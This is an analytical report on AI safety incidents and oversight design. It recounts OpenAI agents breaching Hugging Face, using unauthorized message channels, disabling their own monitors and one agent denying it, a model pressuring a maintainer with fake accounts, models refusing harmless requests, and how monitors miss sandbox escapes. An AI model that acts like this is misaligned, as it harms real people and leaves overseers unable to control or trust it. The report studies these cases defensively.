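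When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or see how much it mattered. They wiped the board only because they were rebuilding the service anyway, and they let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. Railway managers had received memos about the Åsta line before the collision, so there too somebody in the organisation already knew the lesson.

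More detection might not have helped, because detection had already worked twice. OpenAI lacked a clear rule on who had to be told about such a discovery and who could stop a run. A procedure for this is one of the easier additions to defend, because it creates no work until someone makes one.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

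### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI's monitors that read a model's chain of thought didn't run on these tests, and neither did the protections its customers get. When OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on the record of the incident, it concluded that the system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company's "auto-review" tool, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around OpenAI's products made agents less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

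So the breach was partly a failure to use existing fixes. OpenAI had a reason to leave some of them out, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But a monitor that only watches could have run without spoiling the measurement.

The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because it used the system deployed in August. By then OpenAI had used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting these particular behaviours. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that the monitor may identify a problem only after the agent has finished an action, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. That delay would have been manageable here, because with a day's notice staff could have stopped the tests before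 agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also failed to follow its own policy on chain-of-thought training. It tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, because enough of that pressure could teach models to hide their reasoning from monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that it had done this by accident while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

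### The August requirements

On 26 August OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where the model uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use of tools. If a severe alert goes off and responders can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

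Other changes limit what agents can reach. Untrusted code has to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so one flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also training models to report broken or impossible tasks, to stop safely when they can't finish, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. This training addresses the reasons agents looked for a way out, which the July repair did not.

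The technical report lists 34 changes. Fourteen concern the security of research systems, 13 concern training and testing models, four concern incident response, and three concern chain-of-thought monitoring. At least six (about 18%) restrict what a workload can do regardless of how the model behaves. That share is higher than the 6% to 8% of recommendations in Australian hospitals that researchers rated as strong, though the categories don't match exactly. None of the 34 changes removes an existing check, and two describe what seems to be the same tool for shutting tests down. The plan therefore includes some well-chosen fixes but also increases the total number of rules.

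OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents might not resemble this one. The problem also extended beyond one research model. In an August interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

### Nineteen cases, most of them months old

In early September, outsiders revealed another incident before OpenAI did. The company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, much as they had used the package service. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident didn't fit either category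 well.

OpenAI responded on 16 September with a voluntary reporting scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case for review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI described its earlier approach to disclosure as "ad hoc", according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

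The company published six cases with the scheme. In one, OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased Astra model told itself to ignore its developers' messages. In three others, agents moved files or messages through channels they had no permission to use. The earliest of these dates from October 2025, when a model uploaded material to a public site so that it would have a web page to cite. Agents had therefore been using unauthorized channels at least nine months before the Hugging Face breach.

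By 16 October the published total of cases had reached 19. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case that the company rated critical, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, so training may have rewarded some of the behaviour.

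The dates of the main incidents show how much the delay varied.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model evades restrictions | Before July, exact dates not given | During monitored use | 20 July |
| Agents exchange notes and reach the internet through the package service | From May | Partly in late May, again on 27 June | August |
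| Agent spends money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Automated grader tries to submit fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |
| Agents weaken their own monitoring | Not given | Not given | October |

Delays in finding incidents could by themselves produce the cluster in May and June, so the cluster does not show that the summer's fixes worked. Suppose ten incidents happen every month and, each month, staff find half of those they haven't yet found. By the end of October they would know of about nine from June, seven or eight from August, and five from September, even though nothing had improved. It will not be possible to say much about the autumn of 2026 until 2027.

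OpenAI published the grader's misconduct within ten days, a hopeful sign given that it took nearly four months to publish the cryptocurrency payment. The company says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluations, so it may be finding incidents sooner. If so, the published record will exaggerate how many incidents are recent. OpenAI also hasn't said how many runs the 19 cases came from, so nobody can calculate a rate.

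### Agents that disabled their own monitors

The August requirements failed in a new way within two months. In October OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the monitoring of their own work during routine coding jobs. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that a researcher had told a GPT Sol 6.1 agent not to send any messages about its task. The agent apparently took this to include safety alerts and turned them off. The other agent, a GPT-6 Astra, left out the connection to the monitor while moving a program to a new system, supposedly to match a reference version. When researchers asked, it denied removing anything.

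Both agents had reasoned about whether to keep the monitoring before they disabled it. OpenAI said that disabling it might reflect harmless over-persistence or a specific tendency to avoid monitors, and that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Clearer instructions should help with an agent that reads "no messages" too literally, but they would do little about one that tends to avoid monitors.

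The incident also exposed a gap in the rule. OpenAI doesn't require monitoring when it evaluates weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, so its systems had a way to run a test without a monitor. A more capable model could set up a test incorrectly and use the same bypass. The exemption was reasonable, because monitoring every weak model would take effort and produce unnecessary alerts. But a developer that exempts some cases to limit the burden has to make sure the exemption can't be used for the cases the rule was written to cover.

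OpenAI gave its auto-review tool specific instructions to block attempts to disable this monitoring, although the tool was already supposed to stop agents from getting around security measures. This patch is narrow, and an agent may find another way to run unmonitored. OpenAI is also working towards requiring a safety case for every type of workload, meaning a documented argument that the workload is safe under stated conditions, including how much monitoring it needs. Its systems would automatically end any workload without a valid safety case, so an agent that removed its monitor could no longer run, however it had done so.

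### Do newer models misbehave less?

Anthropic tests successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to measure how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate of this known failure fell by more than 90% within a year. Almost all of the fall had come by Opus 5.5, and the difference between the last two models is too small to mean much.

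In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked part of the job. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. These mixed results fit the model described earlier, in which new faults keep appearing.

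Newer models also seem harder to catch when they misbehave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news account of this research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. It reports that in the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, which AISI identified only by a code name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

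These figures overstate the danger in some respects. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its protections off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Combining the two trends gives a rough estimate of how often models overstep unnoticed. If Mythos 5 overstepped in 39% of cases and went unnoticed in 15% of those, about 5.9% of all cases would be unnoticed oversteps. If Mythos 5.2 overstepped in 3.1% of cases and went unnoticed in 45% of those, the figure would be about 1.4%. On this estimate, unnoticed oversteps fall by about three-quarters because the improvement in behaviour outweighs the loss in monitoring. This is only an indication, since the numbers come from different tests: AISI told its models to attempt an escape, while Anthropic counted what models did without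 being told to. The advantage would disappear if Mythos 5.2 overstepped in more than 13% of real cases.

A fix that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning can also stop working without anybody removing it, if the next model no longer writes down what the monitor is meant to check. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified material out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's August requirements depend heavily on monitors that read reasoning.

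### When a model suspects a test

The fall from 39% to 3.1% would mean less if Mythos 5.2 behaved well mainly because it knew it was being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and rated how far signs of test awareness were connected to what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

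In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and acts naturally otherwise. If it suspects a share *s* of the tests, its natural rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by 1 − *s*. The measured rate of 3.1% then gives the following natural rates.

| Share of tests the model suspects | Rate when it does not suspect a test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 76% | 13% |
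| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If the share is 43%, most of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. If it is 92%, there has been no improvement, and if it is 96%, the newer model could be twice as bad. The conclusion depends on which share applies to the sandbox test, and neither the 43% nor the 92% comes from that test. The 43% seems closer to the right figure for the calculation, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. A substantial real improvement is therefore more likely than not, but the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% might suggest.

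Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI published its first report on 4 August and found no real-world harm.

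Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. A model that mistakes a real person for part of a test is dangerous, however well it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

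Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, since models keep getting better at recognising them. Records of ordinary work would be more useful, because most of it is not a test and the model has less reason to suspect one. OpenAI now monitors enough of its models' activity to produce such records, provided it publishes the number of sessions along with the number of failures and its monitors can still read what the models are doing.

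## What added safeguards cost in AI systems

Most of what a model does is harmless, so monitoring nearly all of it can produce far more false alarms than true ones, even when the monitor is accurate. Each new rule also adds to what a model or person must keep in mind. If resilience engineers are right about rules piling up, these drawbacks should be visible in AI systems by now. Researchers and developers have measured several of them, though much of the data comes from Anthropic, which sells the products concerned.

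### When most alarms are false

Even a low false alarm rate adds up across many checks. If 30 independent checks each wrongly fire on 1% of acceptable tasks, only about 74% of those tasks (0.99³⁰) pass every check, and the other 26% are interrupted. Keeping interruptions to 1% would require each check to misfire on only about one acceptable task in 3,000.

Real checks overlap, so they interrupt fewer acceptable tasks than independent checks would. Suppose the 30 checks run on three models, and the ten that share each model always misfire on the same tasks. Together, the 30 checks then interrupt only about 3% of acceptable tasks. But checks that share a model probably also miss the same dangers, so the developer has closer to three checks than 30.

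Real misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad sessions but also flags 1% of good ones. A million sessions would produce about 95 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those 95 bad sessions takes nearly 1,700 hours. The table shows how this changes with a better monitor, a second stage of review or fewer bad sessions.

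| Situation | True alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Monitor catches 99% of bad sessions | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Monitor flags only 0.1% of good sessions | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Second stage confirms 90% of true alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Original monitor, but bad sessions are ten times rarer | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

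Cutting false alarms makes each remaining alarm much more likely to be real, while catching more bad sessions barely changes that likelihood. A second stage helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If it runs on the same model and dismisses only half of the false alarms, reviewers still have 5,000 to read. It also discards some true alarms, which raises the number of missed bad sessions in the table from five to about 14. When Anthropic tested Claude Code's two-stage check on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, adding the second stage also raised the share missed, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

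As the last row shows, if fixes make bad sessions rarer, each alarm is less likely to be real, even though the monitor is as good as before. Staff then have more reason to ignore the alarms. A developer that makes its models safer therefore has to keep lowering its monitors' false alarm rate too.

How much each false alarm disrupts the work matters as much as how many there are. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. The check mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session with 100 of them has a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block. That would be intolerable if every block ended the session or required a person to step in.

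Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either point, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so nearly every prompt was a false alarm. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The rise may reflect tired users, better-behaved models or a different way of counting. Attentive users would also approve most prompts, since most commands are safe. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of fatigue, because they refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

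Many users also changed their settings to get around a safeguard that officially still applied, much like the nurses who scanned a spare barcode. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

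Requiring approval for every action left many users with no approval step at all. This is the clearest sign so far of overconstraint in AI oversight, because it comes from people's real work.

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with the automated check. It launched auto mode in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode suspends any standing rule broad enough to let dangerous commands skip the check while it is on. OpenAI likewise adjusted its cautious initial safeguards for the long-running model to reduce interruptions.

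Keeping the human approval prompts alongside the check would have added very little protection in Anthropic's experiment. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the check blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted people throughout every session.

People do seem attentive when an agent asks them about something larger. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some presumably reject a plan because it wouldn't produce what they want, not because they spotted a danger, but they must still have read it. Since human attention is limited, developers would probably do better to ask people to review a few plans than hundreds of commands.

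### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also be too cautious by itself. Developers measure this by counting how often it refuses questions that touch on sensitive subjects but are fine to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for such questions in 16 areas and seven languages, as well as results for harmful requests. Anthropic tested its models with and without the standing instructions they receive on its website, claude.ai.

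| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, with instructions | Harmful requests given some help, model alone | Harmful requests given some help, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The instructions made every model refuse more harmless requests, though by less than one percentage point. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful, the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers per million requests to Fable 5.1 and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or 70 for each harmful answer prevented. That seems worthwhile if the harmful answer would help someone build a weapon, but much less so if it would describe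 a risky diet.

Added safety training sometimes makes a model refuse more harmless requests, but it doesn't have to. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, however, needless refusals on the website fell by about 40%, while the share of harmful requests that received help stayed the same.

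These refusal rates don't include the effect of classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations when the public uses a model. When a classifier fires on a Fable model, it can switch the user to a less capable one, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifiers on the first version fired often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals.

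Someone found a jailbreak, a way around an Anthropic model's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then added another classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

Over the next two months, Anthropic reduced how often its safeguards interrupted users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session on cybersecurity.

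Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from deciding to permit more activities, such as searching a program's source code for flaws. Even so, Fable 5.1 withstood automated attacks about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic was maintaining the safeguard as well as adding to it, which is not typical of ossification.

Safeguards still measurably reduce performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so comparing the two isolates the safeguards' effect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, caused by cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks. paddo also notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests occurred on the fallback model, so switching to it to protect against one danger can leave the user with a model that is easier to attack.

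Refusal counts can also miss some drawbacks of safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that it limits Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. A user who gets a weaker answer may not know it, and a tester who counts refusals won't record it. Other users leave. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's safeguards no longer limit the harm they can do.

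Vetting users is another way to reduce false alarms. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for the more permissive model, an arrangement Anthropic continues in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Misuse should be rarer among vetted users, so a sensitive classifier would catch less of it while annoying them just as much. But applying takes effort, and a student with an innocent question about viruses is unlikely to do it.

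### How many instructions a model can follow

Rules written into a model's instructions have a different drawback, because the model might follow each one less reliably as the list grows. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. The models tended to do better on instructions near the start of the list.

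*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this research and describes how the decline differed between models. Some lost accuracy steadily as instructions were added, while others, including OpenAI's o3, were almost flawless up to a critical number and then deteriorated quickly. The second pattern would be harder to manage for a developer who adds one rule after each incident, because each new rule appears harmless until the model suddenly starts dropping instructions.

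Models have since become much better at this task. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, reran the benchmark in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. GPT-5.5 kept 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize puts the typical limit at about 2,000 instructions, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier.

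Some of the newer models failed for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the report, apparently because combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" triggered a safety filter. The filter was more likely to trigger as the list grew, even when the added words were chosen to be harmless. Arize had to remove suspicious words before it could run the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

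Models do much worse with instructions that are harder than including a word. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short text, such as a ban on one letter or an exact number of paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules about wording and layout. By 80 rules, none of the models produced a response that obeyed every rule.

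The same model can manage 5,000 instructions in one test and fail at seven in another because the tasks and scoring differ. A required word only has to appear once, but a ban on a letter affects every word the model writes. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words lacks about 50 of them, so it would fail a test that required every one. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so small error rates compound. A model that follows each of 100 rules 99% of the time will follow all 100 only 37% of the time. Letting a model correct its own work, or try up to five times, helped it handle only one or two more constraints.

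Safety rules are probably easier to follow than this, because few of them apply to any one task. A rule against deleting cloud storage is irrelevant when a model is drafting a letter. Many safety rules are also prohibitions, and Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which compliance with prohibitions hardly fell when models had to do another task at the same time, while compliance with requirements about the end of an answer fell by up to 50%. Long sessions are more of a worry. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation, and by more than 38% when several applied at once.

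Ideally, an agent's developer would know how many rules its model can follow at once. Kutomanov tries to measure this using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That fell to about 18 when the density of replacements was at its maximum. These figures are not a direct guide to current models or to safety rules, but a developer could use the method to check how close a model is to its limit before adding another rule.

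### Long instruction files for coding agents

Instructions for AI agents in real use are longer and messier than those in most experiments. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models generally performed worse as either number grew, and the best model then available followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a long job into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

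Many programmers keep a file of instructions for coding agents with their code, often describing the project, the tests to run and the conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether such files help. Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a file (641 words on average) and 300 tasks from projects without one. The agents worked with no file, with an AI-written file and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

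Context files written by developers raised coding agents' success by an average of 2.4%, and AI-written files lowered it slightly, but chance could explain either result. Costs rose by more than 20% on average, mainly because the agents followed the files and did more testing and exploring. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also detected no improvement in correctness across three projects, but could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary test runs.

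The first result is relevant to oversight because the agents obeyed their instructions. When an agent follows an instruction, it can cost money on every task, even if it rarely changes the outcome. But both studies judged the agents by whether their code worked, so a rule against publishing a customer's data could be valuable without affecting the score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only requirements that the agent can't find in the project's other documentation, and testing a file before adopting it.

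### Can software tolerate more rules than people?

Much of the evidence about clutter comes from hospitals and building sites, where staff run out of time and patience in a way that software doesn't. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. A thousand checks that take a millisecond each add one second to a task. On this view, an AI developer can keep thousands of rules that would overwhelm hospital staff, and we can learn little from the limits of human staff about how far AI oversight can grow.

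This is right about checks written as ordinary code with exact conditions, such as a monthly spending limit, but only partly right about AI monitors, which have to interpret their rules. A monitor with a long list of rules may miss a violation, just as an agent with a long list may commit one. Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. An AI judge rated 66% of the answers as fully compliant, but a mechanical check by a program found that only 21% were. Current judges are presumably better, but developers also need them to apply more rules and judge harder cases.

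A developer could divide 300 rules among 30 monitors, so that each has only ten to apply, but this brings back the problem of 30 checks that each raise false alarms. The developer has to choose between fewer monitors that may fail to apply some of their rules and more monitors that interrupt more work. Better models ease both problems but don't remove this tradeoff.

Cases that software can't settle also have to wait for people. Claude Code's check is still sometimes wrong about what a user has consented to, and Anthropic found no rewording of its instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to checking each comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code.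 OpenAI's rule that responders should investigate a severe alert within 30 minutes likewise requires enough people who understand the system to be available at any hour.

These reviewers can handle only so many cases. If each works six hours a day and takes ten minutes per alarm, the original monitor in the table would require about 280 days of a reviewer's work per million sessions, and the two-stage version about 16. If use grows fourfold and nothing else changes, the workload also grows fourfold. Adding reviewers helps for a while, but most of them would spend nearly all their time on harmless sessions, as doctors do when they learn to dismiss warnings.

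Somebody also has to know which rules exist and whether they still make sense. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to maintain instruction files as carefully as other settings, and one of its examples is an automated reviewer whose header misstated how many rules it had. Software can apply such a list indefinitely, so there may be no frustrated user to point out that half the rules are obsolete.

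## Whether safeguards can be removed without weakening oversight

How rigid oversight becomes depends as much on removing safeguards as on adding them. A safeguard that has caught nothing for a year may be unnecessary, or it may guard against something that happens once in five years. The American railways that shortened their rule books saw no obvious jump in injuries, but an AI developer can't infer from that which of its own monitors it can remove.

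### Two views of what a rule is for

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two competing views. In the first, managers impose rules on staff as fixed and complete limits, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, experienced workers build the rules and keep adjusting them, and much of their skill lies in adapting a rule to the situation.

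When people stop following a rule, a manager who sees rules as limits will enforce it harder, while one who sees rules as a resource for experts will ask whether it still fits the work and may scrap it.

In the second part of the same work, Hale and Borys try to combine the two views in a management cycle that centres on monitoring and adapting rules. The people who have to follow a rule help write it, then keep discussing it with their immediate supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts.

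*Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) sets out a nine-step cycle for managing rules. For a new activity, an organisation works out the risks and controls, decides which controls need a written rule, writes the rule, tests and approves it, and trains people to use and adapt it. Staff then apply the rule and deal with exceptions while supervisors monitor how it works. After an evaluation, managers enforce a good rule and redesign or scrap a bad or superfluous one. Removing rules is therefore a routine part of the cycle and doesn't have to wait for a special campaign.

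Hale and Borys drew their framework from the literature and offered it for testing in the field, so it is not a proven method. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, uses a similar cycle for its new rules. It sets outcomes and measures for a rule, monitors them, and considers a fuller assessment if it sees signs of a problem. The assessment can lead to clearer guidance, more monitoring, or a process to change or revoke the rule. A rule that does no good but causes no visible harm may never trigger an assessment, so an AI developer that wants to find clutter would also have to review some rules that show no signs of a problem.

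### Retiring one AI monitor

Suppose a developer responded to the deleted folder by adding a monitor that blocks any delete command outside the folder the user named. The developer recorded at the time that the monitor was meant to stop agents from destroying other people's files. A year later, the developer confines agents to the named folder by default, although a user can grant access to a second one. An engineer then proposes to remove the monitor.

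In the last three months the monitor has blocked 4,000 commands in two million sessions. That number alone doesn't show whether the monitor can be removed safely, because the folder limit might have stopped the same commands. So the engineers replay all 4,000 on a copy of the system with the monitor off and the folder limit on. The limit stops 3,900. The other 100 come from sessions in which the user had granted access to a second folder. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each of these, about 17 hours in total, and find that three would have destroyed something valuable.

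The monitor is therefore redundant in most sessions and useful in a few. The developer decides to keep it wherever an agent can reach a second folder and to try removing it everywhere else. The developer still has one more rule than if it had removed the monitor entirely, but far fewer people will notice it.

During the trial, the monitor records the commands it would have blocked in the confined sessions but lets them run. Hospitals and railways can rarely test a removal so easily. The developer wants to be 95% confident that serious deletions get past the folder limit less than once in a million sessions. That requires about three million sessions without such a deletion, because if the true rate were one per million, the chance of seeing none in that many would be 5%. At roughly 150,000 confined sessions a week, the trial takes 20 weeks.

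The developer may well release a new model before the 20 weeks are up, and most of the evidence would then be about the old one. Evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary goes out of date when the model is replaced, as a fix can. The developer can shorten the next trial by replaying past commands, but a replay shows only what earlier models tried to do.

Before the trial starts, the developer also writes down what would make it restore the monitor. A single serious deletion that gets past the folder limit is enough, and so is a new tool that lets an agent bypass the limit when deleting files. Better still, the software can turn the monitor back on whenever a session gains access to a second folder, so that nobody has to remember that wider access calls for the monitor. The developer keeps the crowded-drive test in its pre-release evaluations.

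### Drift towards danger

Organisations also lose safeguards without deciding to, as Rasmussen (1997) describes in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both keep making small changes, most of them harmless. Rasmussen compares these changes to the random movements of molecules in a gas, but the two pressures give them a direction, and over time the work moves towards the limit of what is safe. If people cross that limit and can't step back, there may be an accident.

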